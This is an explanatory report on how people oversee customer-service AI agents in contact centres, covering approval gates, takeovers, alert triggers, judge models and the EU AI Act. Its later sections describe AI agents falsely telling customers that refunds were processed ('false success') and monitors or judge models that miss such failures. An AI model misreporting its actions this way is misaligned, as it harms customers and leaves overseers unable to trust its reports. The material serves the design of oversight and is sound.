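# Human oversight of AI agents in contact centres: monitoring, takeover and correction

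## AI agents in contact centres and the ways a person can step in

A contact centre is the part of a company that deals with customers remotely, by phone, chat, e-mail and similar channels. Many companies now let an AI agent, a system built on a language model, handle some of these conversations. The agent can also act in company systems, for example by issuing a refund. Often a person, the overseer, watches many such conversations at once and can step in when one goes wrong. Contact centres have long called their human staff "agents" too, so here "agent" means the software and "workers" means the people who serve customers.

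### How a contact centre works

Most of the technology in a contact centre predates AI agents. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) describes the path of a call to an airline. The caller first reaches an automated menu, which may resolve the matter without a worker; at many banks of the time, roughly 80% of calls ended there. A caller who wants a person goes on to an automatic call distributor, a switch that matches calls to workers by language, skill and availability. If no suitable worker is free, the caller waits in a queue, and some callers hang up before anyone answers. The worker looks up and changes records while talking to the customer, and often has work to finish after the call ends.

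Handle time is the total time a worker spends on one contact, including talking, keeping the customer on hold and wrapping up afterwards. Occupancy is the share of their available time that workers spend handling contacts. In an example from Gans and colleagues, 2,850 one-minute calls arrive every half hour. That is enough work for 95 people who never pause, so the centre puts 100 on the phones and runs at 95% occupancy. Wages make up 60–70% of a typical centre's operating costs, so managers track workers' time closely and find AI agents appealing because they need no wage. The people who oversee those agents face the same pressure to save time.

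Team leaders, called supervisors in most software, look after a group of workers. They watch the queue, help with hard cases and check quality, usually by listening to a random sample of each worker's calls and judging whether the worker solved the problem and handled the conversation as prescribed. Nobody checks the other calls, and for those the company relies on the worker's own judgement.

### A refund, from greeting to payment

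Suppose a customer opens a chat and writes that she returned a £60 pair of shoes two weeks ago and has not been refunded. The company's software passes her message to the language model, together with standing instructions and the relevant policies. The AI agent greets her and asks for the order number and something to confirm who she is. To look up the order, the model produces a structured request, ordinary software runs it, and the result (the warehouse received the shoes on the 3rd) goes back to the model as text. The AI agent checks this against the refund policy. It then instructs the payment system to refund £60 to the original card, tells the customer to expect the money within five days, writes a note on her record and closes the chat.

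The AI agent can make a mistake at any step. It may pick up the wrong order, misread the policy, or promise the money in five days when the bank takes ten. A recorded menu could make few of these errors because somebody had written all its answers in advance. Some errors also stay fixable for longer than others. While the conversation is still about facts and policy, a person can fix a mistake by giving the customer the right information. After the payment instruction, that is no longer enough because the money has moved.

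Companies send only some customer chats to AI agents. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the arrangement at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, which began using an AI agent in customer service in May 2024. Alibaba gave the AI agent chats about standardised issues, which it could handle, and sent the rest straight to people. A designated worker supervised each of the AI agent's chats and remained responsible for completing the service. Because one person can monitor only a limited number of chats, algorithms flagged those at elevated risk of failure, and the supervising worker then took over and finished them. Any transfer of a conversation from the AI agent to a person is an escalation, whoever or whatever triggers it, and an escalation started by the overseer is called a takeover.

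### An example centre

In a hypothetical contact centre, AI agents take 1,200 conversations an hour, each lasting six minutes on average, and 3% of conversations need a person at some point.

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives a rule for calculating how many conversations are live at once, L = λW. The average number of items in a system (L) equals the average rate at which they arrive (λ) multiplied by the average time each one spends there (W). With 1,200 conversations arriving an hour, or 20 a minute, and each lasting six minutes on average, an average of 20 × 6 = 120 are live at once.

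The centre's 1,200 conversations an hour last an average of six minutes each, for a total of 7,200 conversation-minutes. Dividing that by the 60 minutes in an hour gives an average of 120 conversations in progress at any moment. The formula works even if some chats take one minute and others twenty, and regardless of the order in which they finish, but arrival rates and durations must stay fairly steady over the period.

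It also gives only an average. Little and Graves use the example of a maternity ward with five births a day and an average stay of 2.5 days. The ward holds 12.5 mothers on average, but a hospital that bought 13 beds for it would soon run short. In the example centre, if customers arrive independently of one another and the AI agent answers each at once, the number of live conversations has a standard deviation of about 11, so counts of 100 or 140 are not unusual.

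At 1,200 conversations an hour, the 3% that need a person come to 36, or one every 100 seconds on average, scattered among 1,164 that don't. Delays also increase the number of live conversations. If one conversation in ten has to wait two extra minutes for a person, the average length rises from 6 minutes to 6.2 and the number of live conversations from 120 to 124.

### From listening in to overseeing software

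Most of the controls that overseers use on AI agents were first used on human workers. Webex's *Monitor agents on a call*, the manual for one widely sold phone system, describes the traditional set. A supervisor can listen silently to a live call, "whisper" advice that the worker hears and the customer does not, or "barge in" and join the conversation. The supervisor can listen to only one worker at a time, and during a barge-in cannot transfer the call or drop the worker from it. These limits suggest that the designers assumed a competent person would stay on the line.

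In 2024, Amazon extended barging from calls to chats, so a manager can join an ongoing chat and then remove the worker or end the chat altogether (AWS, *Amazon Connect now allows contact center managers to join ongoing chats*, 2024). Managers can also set rules that automatically alert them when a live conversation may need a person, such as when the sentiment score (a software estimate of the customer's mood) is low.

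Some vendors adapted their tools for supervising human workers directly to AI agents. Salesforce's *Omnichannel supervisor* describes a flag that a worker raises to ask a supervisor for help, after which the two talk privately. Salesforce's Spring '25 release gave supervisors a separate tab for AI agents, and according to UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors*, a company can configure the AI agent to raise the same flag. *AI supervisor*, part of the documentation for the online-shop platform UltraCart, describes a text box for whispering to the AI agent, next to buttons marked Listen and Take Over. Cresta (2025), a vendor of contact-centre software, says its product "modernizes familiar oversight workflows" and gives the person at the screen a new job title, AI Supervisor.

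The controls keep their familiar names but work differently with AI agents. A human worker who hears a whisper understands it, can object that the customer has already tried that, and will remember it on the next call. A whisper to an AI agent is extra text for the model to process. It makes the right reply more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the advice is lost when the chat ends unless somebody stores it. More importantly, the worker used to be the first safeguard and the team leader the second. When an AI agent handles the conversation, the overseer is the only person on the company's side and has perhaps a hundred other conversations to attend to.

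### The forms of intervention

*Forget about handoffs. The future is jazz*, from the industry newsletter Service Matters, lists four ways a person can step into a live AI conversation: authorise a reply or action, prompt the AI agent, write a message that is sent verbatim, or take over. It also includes a flag for later review, which does not help the customer in the current chat. A more drastic option, not on that list, is to stop the AI agent for everyone. The times in the table are unmeasured guesses for the example centre, meant to show proportions.

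| Form of intervention | Overseer's time | Effect on the customer | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve an action | 30 seconds a request | Waits until somebody answers the request | A wrong payment, cancellation or other act |
| Instruct the AI agent privately | 1 minute, plus a look at the result | Little or none | A wrong answer not yet given |
| Send one message in its place | 1 to 2 minutes | A short pause | One false or badly judged reply |
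| Take over | 5 minutes or more | A pause while the overseer reads back | Later AI errors in that conversation |
| Stop the AI agent for all customers | Minutes to do, hours to manage | Everyone queues for a worker | The same fault in further conversations |

An **approval gate** is a point at which the AI agent must wait for a person's consent. Gradient Labs' *Ask a human* describes one for a company whose policy sends large transaction disputes to a person. The AI agent verifies the account, collects the amount and the customer's reasons, and passes a summary to a worker. It then tells the customer that a colleague is looking at the request, and continues chatting while it waits. Once the worker approves, the AI agent informs the customer and closes the case. The summary saves time because the approver doesn't have to read the whole conversation. But if the AI agent has misunderstood the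 customer, the summary will contain the same mistake, and an approver who reads only the summary may not notice it.

If one conversation in ten at the example centre leads to a refund, and each approval takes thirty seconds, the 120 approval requests an hour would keep one person at 100% occupancy, and customers would queue behind every slow decision. Approving every reply would take far more staff time. ASAPP's *Human-in-the-Loop Agent (HILA)*, a vendor's product page, describes an "Approver mode" in which a person reviews every response before the customer sees it, and suggests it as a way to start. At eight replies a conversation and ten seconds a reply, the example centre would need about 27 people reading without a break.

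**Instructing the AI agent.** Either the person or the AI agent can start this. In ASAPP's *Human in the loop*, the company specifies in advance when the AI agent should ask for help, a person supplies guidance or information or carries out a task, and the AI agent answers the customer itself. Cresta's typical examples are a request for a fee waiver and a question that the AI agent's stored knowledge does not cover. This is probably the most efficient form of intervention when the AI agent only lacks a fact, since the overseer can fix the conversation with a line of text and leave. It works less well when the AI agent has misjudged the customer, because the same model will write the next reply.

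The overseer can write a single message, which the customer receives word for word, and then let the AI agent carry on. This makes sense when the wording matters, as with an apology after a bereavement or a statement that commits the company. Because the AI agent must then continue from a message it didn't write, it is a good idea for the overseer to read the next reply too.

In a **takeover**, the overseer replaces the AI agent. They must first find out what has already happened, then handle the case until it closes or a colleague picks it up. Service Matters argues that companies rely on takeover far too much, because a customer may need judgement for one question and only routine handling for the next, yet usually cannot go back to the AI agent after a handoff. The newsletter expects lighter interventions to leave takeover for "a small fraction of exceptions". It gives no figures for this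 prediction, but its complaint about one-way handoffs is fair.

**Stopping the AI agent.** All the other forms of intervention deal with one conversation at a time, so they cannot fix a fault in the AI agent's instructions. If a badly worded policy update causes a wrong refund in 5% of conversations, the example centre makes 60 such errors an hour, and an overseer who catches ten still misses 50. Halting the AI agent ends the errors at once, but it also strands 120 customers mid-conversation, with 20 more arriving each minute. If workers needed the same six minutes per conversation, 120 of them would have to be free. A switch that turns off only refunds is much easier to use, but it has to be built beforehand.

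Two products each offer several ways for a person to step in. Cresta's Agent Operations Center, according to Smart Customer Service's *Cresta Launches Agent Operations Center*, alerts supervisors to conversations such as payment disputes and lets them view several at once. Supervisors can instruct the AI agent, send the customer a direct message through it, or force a handoff. GetVocal's Control Center puts more emphasis on staff approval. Smart Customer Service's *GetVocal Introduces Control Center* describes an AI agent that asks staff to approve sensitive actions and advise on unusual cases. Staff can also instruct it or take over without being asked. Neither launch report mentions a switch that halts the AI agent for all customers, so a buyer should ask about one.

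### Consent before the act, or watching during it

An approval gate prevents the AI agent from acting until a person agrees, while the other controls let it act on its own and allow a person to interrupt.

The term "human in the loop" is used for several different roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's feedback trains the model. *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services* (2025) uses a separate term, "human-on-the-loop", for a person who supervises a system designed to run from start to finish without planned intervention, and cites Salesforce's monitoring screens as an example. The industry does not keep to this distinction. Alibaba's arrangement is called "human-in-the-loop" although its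 workers supervise and step in, and a customer quoted by Cresta uses the same phrase for a product that is largely for monitoring.

Asking what happens if the overseer does nothing for two minutes is a better guide to an arrangement than its label. In the refund chat, the £60 stays where it is and the customer grows impatient if there is a gate, but without one the money has gone, rightly or wrongly. An understaffed gate produces a visible queue and complaints, though it can also fail quietly when approvers click yes without reading. Understaffed monitoring produces no visible sign, because a conversation that nobody looked at leaves the same record as one that somebody checked and found in order.

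Requiring human approval for every action would bring back most of the labour that the company hoped to save. GetVocal's product announcement contrasts the risk of an AI that acts alone with the burden of having people review everything. Most real arrangements combine the two approaches, requiring approval for a few actions and having people monitor the rest. The AI agent's speed limits what monitoring can prevent. The agent may send a payment instruction a second or two after checking the policy, too soon for an overseer with 120 conversations on the screen to stop it. The same overseer has a fair chance of stepping in when the agent has been misinforming a customer for four minutes, if something draws their attention to that chat in time.

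## Deciding which conversations and actions need a person

An AI agent can send a payment before an overseer has time to react, so the company has to decide beforehand which payments must wait for a person's approval. It has to make the same kind of decision about everything else the agent can say or do.

### Harm, reversal and notice

Carter (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI*, an explainer on the trade site CX Today, divides the software's work into drafting wording, recommending decisions, and committing to decisions by changing a customer's money, identity or access. Staff sample the drafts, spot-check the recommendations and approve every commitment. This scheme is better suited to an assistant that helps a worker than to an AI agent that talks to customers by itself, because the agent's drafts go straight to the customer. A false statement about a cancellation deadline can cost a customer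 more than a wrong refund. The scheme also requires the same approval for a £5 credit as for a change to the bank account that receives someone's pension.

A finer procedure looks at the consequences of an error:

1. List everything the AI agent can change. Carter's inventory includes refunds, fee waivers, identity recovery, new phone numbers, cancellations and complaints that trigger regulatory duties. Add the statements that customers will act on, such as prices, deadlines and safety advice.
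2. For each item, write down the worst error that could plausibly happen in an ordinary month, and who would bear the loss.
3. Find out who could reverse the error, at what cost, and how long they would have.
4. Ask who would notice it, and whether they would notice while there was still time to reverse it.
5. Choose the lightest control that deals with the answers.

A single action needs a person's approval before the AI agent takes it if it could cause damage that nobody could undo in time. Live monitoring suits damage that builds up over several replies and that a person can still put right during the conversation, as in a long billing dispute. Small or easily reversed errors can wait for later review, provided somebody looks for the ones that customers won't report. A person should handle the conversation from the start when the exchange itself could do the harm, because there is no single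 step at which to stop the AI agent.

| Case | Harm from an error | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | A wasted trip | No | The customer, who may not report it | Later review |
| £15 refund | £15 | Rarely worth the effort | The customer, if the refund is too small | Later review, with a cap |
| New payout account | A month's income or more | Seldom | The owner, when the money fails to arrive | Approval gate and a delay |
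| Customer in distress | Possibly grave | No | Perhaps nobody | A person, at once |

A wrong answer about opening hours does little harm to one customer, but the AI agent will probably repeat it to everyone who asks. If one conversation in twenty at the example centre is about a bank holiday, a wrong entry in the stored hours misleads 60 people an hour. Nobody needs to watch those chats live, because a daily comparison of the AI agent's answers with the published hours would find the error.

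For small refunds, the company can work out when human approval saves money. At a staff cost of £24 an hour, a thirty-second approval costs 20p. Let *p* be the share of refunds that are wrong, *c* the share of those that an approver catches, and *L* the average loss on a wrong refund. Approval saves money when *p* × *c* × *L* is greater than 20p. If one refund in a hundred is wrong and the approver catches seven in ten, *L* has to exceed about £29. On these invented figures, a £15 refund goes through without approval, while the £60 refund for the returned shoes waits for it. The cap on unapproved refunds should apply to each customer's total over a month, so that somebody who learns the limit can't get around it by asking twice.

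That calculation leaves out customers who should have received a refund but didn't. The approver sees only the refunds that the AI agent proposes, so reviewers also have to sample the refusals later. They should also sample refunds that nobody complained about, since a customer who receives too much has little reason to report it.

Suppose an online marketplace pays its sellers monthly, and someone opens a chat to change a seller's bank account on file. A thief who has stolen the seller's login will be polite and quick, and the chat will look successful. The seller will find out when the money doesn't arrive. An approver who reads only the chat will be fooled too, so they need evidence from outside it, such as a reply from the phone number already on record. Carter suggests some warning signs: details that don't match, repeated attempts in one session, and phrases such as "lost phone". She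 also cites a claim by Pindrop, which sells fraud detection for phone calls, that about 1 in 127 calls to retail contact centres shows signs of fraud. A vendor's figure deserves some suspicion, but even at a tenth of that rate the example centre would receive about one such contact an hour.

The company can also make the action reversible. If the company writes to the seller's old address and pays nothing into the new account for three days, the real seller has time to object. This is probably the better control for a company that can't staff an approval gate at night.

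The software that carries out the change should enforce the approval step. Instructing the AI agent to ask first makes it likely to ask, but doesn't guarantee it, which is not good enough when a month's income is at stake. Carter recommends giving the AI agent access only to the actions it needs, with hard caps on amounts and actions per hour.

In the last case, a customer of an energy company opens a chat about a late bill and, four messages in, writes that she can't see the point of going on. Every further reply carries risk, so requiring approval for any one action would not help. The company can send some people in her position to a worker from the start, such as those who arrive through a bereavement or hardship page. Others show distress only later. For them, the AI agent needs instructions to escalate at the first sign and to give emergency contacts if no worker is free, and live monitoring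 is needed to catch the signs it misses. The threshold for escalation should be low because a false alarm takes only about five minutes of a worker's time.

### What an approval gate costs

An approval gate makes customers wait, and the wait becomes a problem well before requests reach the 120 an hour that would fill one approver's time. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the standard model of a queue with one server gives an average wait of ρ/(μ − λ), where λ is the rate at which requests arrive, μ is the rate at which the approver can answer them, and ρ is λ/μ. At 60 requests an hour, the average wait is 30 seconds. At 108, it is four and a half minutes, although the approver is still free for six minutes of every hour.

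Adding a second approver cuts the average wait at the full 120 requests to ten seconds, but leaves each approver idle half the time. A manager who watches occupancy will want to fill that time with other work, which will lengthen the wait again.

The company must also decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. If the system approves unanswered requests after two minutes, actions will go ahead without review during the busiest hours, when errors are most likely to go unnoticed. If it rejects them, the AI agent has to tell the customer when a person will look at the case, and someone has to do so by then.

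Requiring a person's approval also risks approval by habit. When one request in a hundred is wrong, an approver who clicks yes every time is right 99 times in a hundred. At 60 requests an hour, a bad one turns up about every hour and forty minutes. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) describes how acceptance becomes routine in high-volume work, especially where reviewers have to justify disagreement at greater length than agreement. This is a law firm's judgement, not a measurement, but tired reviewers have a clear incentive to approve a refund when approving it takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation.

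Making it as easy to refuse a request as to approve it should help, as should not rewarding approvals per hour. Sending people fewer requests to approve probably matters more. If ordinary software lets routine refunds through and passes on only the unusual ones, the approver may find something wrong with one request in ten, which gives them a reason to keep reading. Refusals can also become too frequent. DLA Piper argues that a system that needs constant manual intervention to avoid harm may be unsuitable for the job, and that oversight shouldn't become a permanent workaround.

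### Which uses EU law treats as high-risk

The law classifies work differently. The human-oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Apart from AI in regulated products, these are systems with a use on a closed list, Annex III. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, and a provider cannot remove it simply by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples drawn from the draft, classifies the main contact-centre uses as follows.

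| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | Judging the urgency of emergency calls; chatbots that triage people in a mental-health crisis | Transcribing emergency calls without classifying them |
| Credit | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Helping with an application form; handling complaints about a decision |
| Insurance | Assessing risk or setting prices for life and health cover | Handling health insurance claims |
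| Public benefits | Deciding or recommending who is eligible | Finding the office that should assess an application |

McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes that credit scoring has an exception for fraud detection. Opening hours, deliveries and shop refunds are not on the legal list, so ordinary customer service usually falls outside it. Changing a payout account also falls outside it, even though a thief could exploit the change. A company that uses the list as its risk assessment would therefore leave some of its most dangerous actions without human approval.

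An ordinary system can still become high-risk. The draft's examples include software that listens to callers' voices for anger in order to decide when to pass them to a person. That is awkward for contact centres, since the software's purpose there is to bring in human help sooner. The AI Act's definition of emotion recognition depends on biometric data such as the voice, so an alert triggered by a customer's written words should not count. Many voice tools analyse both ends of the call, and UC Today's *EU AI Act Shock* points out that the Act prohibits inferring the emotions of employees. (There are narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons.)

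If an AI agent collects a customer's income in a chat and passes it to a scoring model, the European Commission would assess the two as one system when their joint output materially influences the lending decision. A product can count as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost any purpose. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not change this if the sales material promotes them. A company that repurposes a general customer-service agent to assess creditworthiness can take on the legal duties of a provider, the party that develops the system or puts it on the market.

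All of this comes from draft guidelines, which the European Commission describes as non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 of the Act deals with design. It requires the provider to deliver a high-risk system in a form that gives overseers certain abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". Paragraph 4 lists five, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in full:

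- (a) Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies. In a contact centre they would need to see the AI agent's actions as well as its messages.
- (b) They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough checking. (Lawyers disagree about whether the Act should have named it.)
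- (c) They can interpret the output correctly. An overseer who reads "refund complete" should know whether the bank has paid or the software has merely sent a request.
- (d) They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. For a payment that nobody can call back, a power to reverse is worthless, and only a gate gives the overseer a real decision.
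- (e) They can intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". With 120 chats in progress, that would presumably mean no half-made payments and a message telling each customer who will answer next.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of the deployer, the company that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the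 system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by complying with their own sector's governance rules.

Neither article sets a maximum span, the number of live AI conversations one overseer is responsible for, so any limit has to be inferred from the words "authority" and "support". DLA Piper observes that the deployer controls how much time reviewers have and how their productivity is measured. A contact centre could therefore fail its own duty by giving the overseer ten seconds to review each chat, even if the supplier had provided every control in Article 14.

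These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Buyers should ask their suppliers in writing how far a new language model inside an old product counts as a significant change.

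### Duties outside the high-risk list

The duty to disclose an AI was not postponed in the same way, and it applies to ordinary customer service. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to build AI agents so that customers learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the article generally applies from 2 August 2026. The one extension is for a separate requirement to mark synthetic text or speech, which providers have until 2 December 2026 to meet if their systems were on the market before 2 August. Companies must also help their staff learn about the AI they work with, although the amended Act no longer requires a sufficient level of knowledge.

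Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where it permits them on the basis of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A £15 refund is unlikely to have such an effect, but a refused health insurance claim might, even though the Commission's examples leave claims handling off the high-risk list. Adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22. DLA Piper reports that Europe's data protection regulators insist on a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

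Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the country's rules on solely automated decisions, which it defines as those in which no person had "meaningful" involvement. The Act permits more of these decisions than the old rules did, with tighter limits for sensitive data, and keeps the right to human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long told companies that the involvement must be active and more than a token gesture. An approver who clicks yes from habit would struggle to meet that standard.

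Other laws give customers a way to reach a person. Spain's customer service law of December 2025 bars large companies and providers of basic services from relying on automated answering alone and lets customers ask for a human. Companies have a year to adapt. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act is still a bill. The version introduced in the Senate in 2025 would require companies to disclose their use of AI and to transfer customers on request to a person in the country.

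A right to reach a person depends on the customer asking for one. It helps a customer whom the AI agent keeps misunderstanding, but not one who believes a wrong answer and leaves satisfied, or the victim in the payout case, who isn't in the conversation. A duty to monitor the AI agent would cover both of these people, but the AI Act imposes no such duty outside its high-risk list. A company can therefore put a working "speak to a person" button on every screen and still have nobody checking what its AI agent does.

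## Finding the live conversations that need attention

An overseer at the example centre can't read all 120 or so live conversations, so software has to pick out the few worth opening. The overseer probably won't see any that the software misses.

### What the screen should show

Suppose the overseer's screen lists these four conversations:

| Reason for the alert | Time since it fired | Pending action | Who has it |
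|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wrote that she can't see the point of going on | 20 seconds | None | Nobody |
| Request for a new payout account from a customer with a "lost phone" | 50 seconds | Account changes in 4 minutes | Nobody |
| AI agent promised a £60 refund, but there is no payment on record | 3 minutes | None | Priya |
| Customer has asked the same question three times | 5 minutes | £15 credit | Nobody |

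The list is in order of risk, meaning how bad the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether a person can still prevent it. Sorting by oldest alert would put the repeated question at the top. Sorting by the software's confidence might do the same, because a question asked three times is easier to detect than despair.

If the alert gives a reason, the overseer knows what to check. With only a red mark, she would have to read the whole chat to find the problem, and in the payout case the chat would look fine anyway. The time matters because conversations last only six minutes on average. If an alert fires in the third minute and waits three more, the customer may have left and then belongs on a list of people to call back. A pending action gives the overseer a deadline. Showing who has each case stops two overseers from opening the same chat, or from each assuming that the other has it.

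Averages don't show an overseer which live conversations need attention. One of them, the containment rate, is the share of conversations that finish without being passed to a person. Google Cloud's *Supervisor assist overview* lists a higher rate among the benefits of the company's monitoring product. If the example centre's AI agent passes on all 36 conversations an hour that need a person, containment is 97%. If a fault stops it from passing on half of them, containment rises to 98.5%, and 18 customers an hour don't get the person they need. A sudden jump in the rate is still worth investigating.

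Average satisfaction has a similar weakness. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated airline and shop customers. Of the conversations they judged satisfactory, 57.5% had failed at the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not indicate whether the task had succeeded. These raters were reading transcripts, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that a refund hadn't arrived, but only long after the conversation had ended.

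### What sets off an alert

Each kind of trigger has its own blind spots.

| Trigger | What it catches late | What it never catches |
|---|---|---|
| Customer asks for a person | Customers who try everything else first | Customers who don't know that anything is wrong |
| Negative sentiment | Polite customers who eventually lose patience | A confident false answer that the customer believes |
| Change of intent | A sensitive request that comes after small talk | A request that the AI agent misunderstood from the start |
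| Repeated turns | Every misunderstanding, because the repeats come first | A wrong answer that the customer accepts at once |
| Risky action | A payment already sent, if there is no approval gate | A false statement, or an action that never happened |
| Policy breach judged by a second model | A bad reply that the customer has already read | Harm that no written policy covers |

The clearest sign that a conversation needs attention is a customer asking for a person, but software that looks for a single keyword will also react to "I spoke to a person yesterday". *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that counts handoff requests and clarifying questions over several turns, then applies a fixed rule to decide whether to escalate. The counts restart when the customer changes topic, so that trouble with one problem doesn't carry over to the next. Counting makes sense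 for clarifying questions but is harder to justify for handoff requests, because it can force a customer to repeat a request that was clear the first time. The reset also means that someone who goes back and forth between a late parcel and its refund may never reach the limit.

To detect a change of intent, the software labels what the customer wants and alerts the overseer when the label changes, for example from a late parcel to closing an account. This misses a thief who starts the chat by asking for a new payout account, because the label doesn't change. It is safer to alert on the sensitive request itself, whenever it comes in the chat.

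Sentiment is a popular trigger, but it misses many dissatisfied customers. Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, examined 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform. Customers had rated 3,911 of them from 1 to 5, and 355 of those ratings were low (3 or less). A language model labelled only 30% of the low-rated conversations "negative", and 71% of the rated conversations with that label had good ratings. One customer who gave a rating of 1 had sent a few civil messages about a refund that wouldn't go through and thanked the company for its help.

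Asking the model to estimate the customer's satisfaction instead gave fewer false alarms. About half of the conversations it flagged had low ratings, but it still found only 31% of all low-rated conversations. Potteiger works for the company that sells the labelling tool, so the low detection rate is more convincing than the improvement. The model also read whole conversations, which a live alert can't do.

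Better software can recognise anger more reliably. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of detecting frustration in a working customer-service system, including keyword rules and off-the-shelf sentiment tools. A language model did best, with a relative improvement of 16% on a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. But anger often comes late in a conversation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* found that chats Alibaba escalated because of a customer's frustration still ended with worse service after a person took over.

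A polite, confident false answer raises no sentiment alert, because the customer has no reason to be upset. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had language models label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that failed, the user gave no sign of a problem. Another 12% were plainly visible failures, and the rest were mixed. Contact centres may do somewhat better, because most of the ChatGPT users sent only one message and so had little chance to object. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to newer models, far fewer answers failed, but most of the failures were still invisible.

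An alert on risky actions is triggered by the log of what the AI agent has done, not by anyone's mood, so it can't react to an action that is missing from the log. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline's AI agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Advani calls this "false success", and it made up 45% of the failures in simulated airline conversations and 47% in retail ones. A simple rule could catch many such cases by alerting the overseer when the AI agent tells a customer it has paid a refund but the payment system shows no payment.

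### A second model as the judge

The most flexible trigger is a second language model that reads the conversation and decides whether the AI agent has broken a policy. *SCOPE* (2026) splits a written policy into yes-or-no questions for the model and combines the answers with ordinary code. For an escalation policy, one question is whether the conversation warranted a person, and the model needs the whole conversation to answer it. Another is whether the AI agent's last reply connected the customer with a person, and the model needs only that reply. If the answers differ, the AI agent has either failed to escalate or escalated needlessly. Such a system can also show the overseer which question produced the alert.

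Definitions of escalation have to be strict. In *SCOPE*, opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as an escalation, but giving the customer a phone number does not. With a looser definition, an AI agent could send a desperate customer to a general helpline and the software would record a successful handoff.

The second model's accuracy depends on what it has to judge. Advani tested whether five models could tell false successes from real ones, using several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving them the full task specification didn't help. The models tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. Bodhwani and colleagues had better results with a judge that was given the AI agent's actions and the customer's goal: 20% of the conversations it approved had failed, compared with 40% of all conversations.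 But the failures in their study included cases where the AI agent openly gave up, which are easier to spot, and their judges were newer models. A second model may therefore be useful for finding poor service in general but still miss a refund that was never made. The payment record is better evidence of whether a refund was made than another model's opinion.

### Google's alert rules

Google's supervisor assist, for example, scans every conversation the AI agent holds and shows an overseer only the ones that match a rule, according to Google Cloud's *User guide* for virtual agents. Overseers mark themselves as available, and the software assigns calls to them in turn. An overseer who wants a worker to take the call clicks "Transfer to agent".

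According to Google Cloud's *User guide* for conversations led by human workers, an alert rule can use a sentiment score, which runs from −1 to 1, or "AI coach", which checks the conversation against conditions that the company writes. The company can require both in one rule, or set up two rules so that either triggers an alert. The guide's sample rules trigger when sentiment falls below −0.01, which is barely below neutral, so a company that copied them would probably get a great many alerts.

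The software scores each customer message and also the conversation so far, and a company should find out which score its rule uses. If nine neutral messages come before a furious one that scores −1, the simple average of all ten is only −0.1. A rule triggered only by an average of −0.3 or lower would miss the furious message.

Each alert includes the rule that triggered it, the time, the channel and a state such as "created" or "acknowledged". The sample alert has no field for pending actions or potential harm, so a company that wants to rank alerts by risk would presumably have to add that information itself.

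Other settings control which events the software sends. One combination sends sentiment scores only after an alert but never sends alerts, so nothing arrives. Google warns against this combination, which would show an overseer the same empty screen as on a quiet afternoon. To test the system, Google tells the company to phone the AI agent, say something negative and watch the call appear. It would be wise to make a second call in which the tester politely accepts a wrong answer.

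### Precision, recall and the threshold

Two measures describe how good an alert is. **Recall** is the share of conversations needing a person that trigger the alert. **Precision** is the share of alerts that are justified.

Suppose an alert at the example centre catches 80% of the conversations that need a person and also fires on 5% of the rest. Each hour it catches 0.80 × 36 ≈ 29 conversations and raises 0.05 × 1,164 ≈ 58 false alarms, for a total of 87 alerts, or one every 41 seconds. Precision is only 29/87, or a third, because there are about 32 ordinary conversations for every one that needs a person. About seven conversations that need a person trigger no alert.

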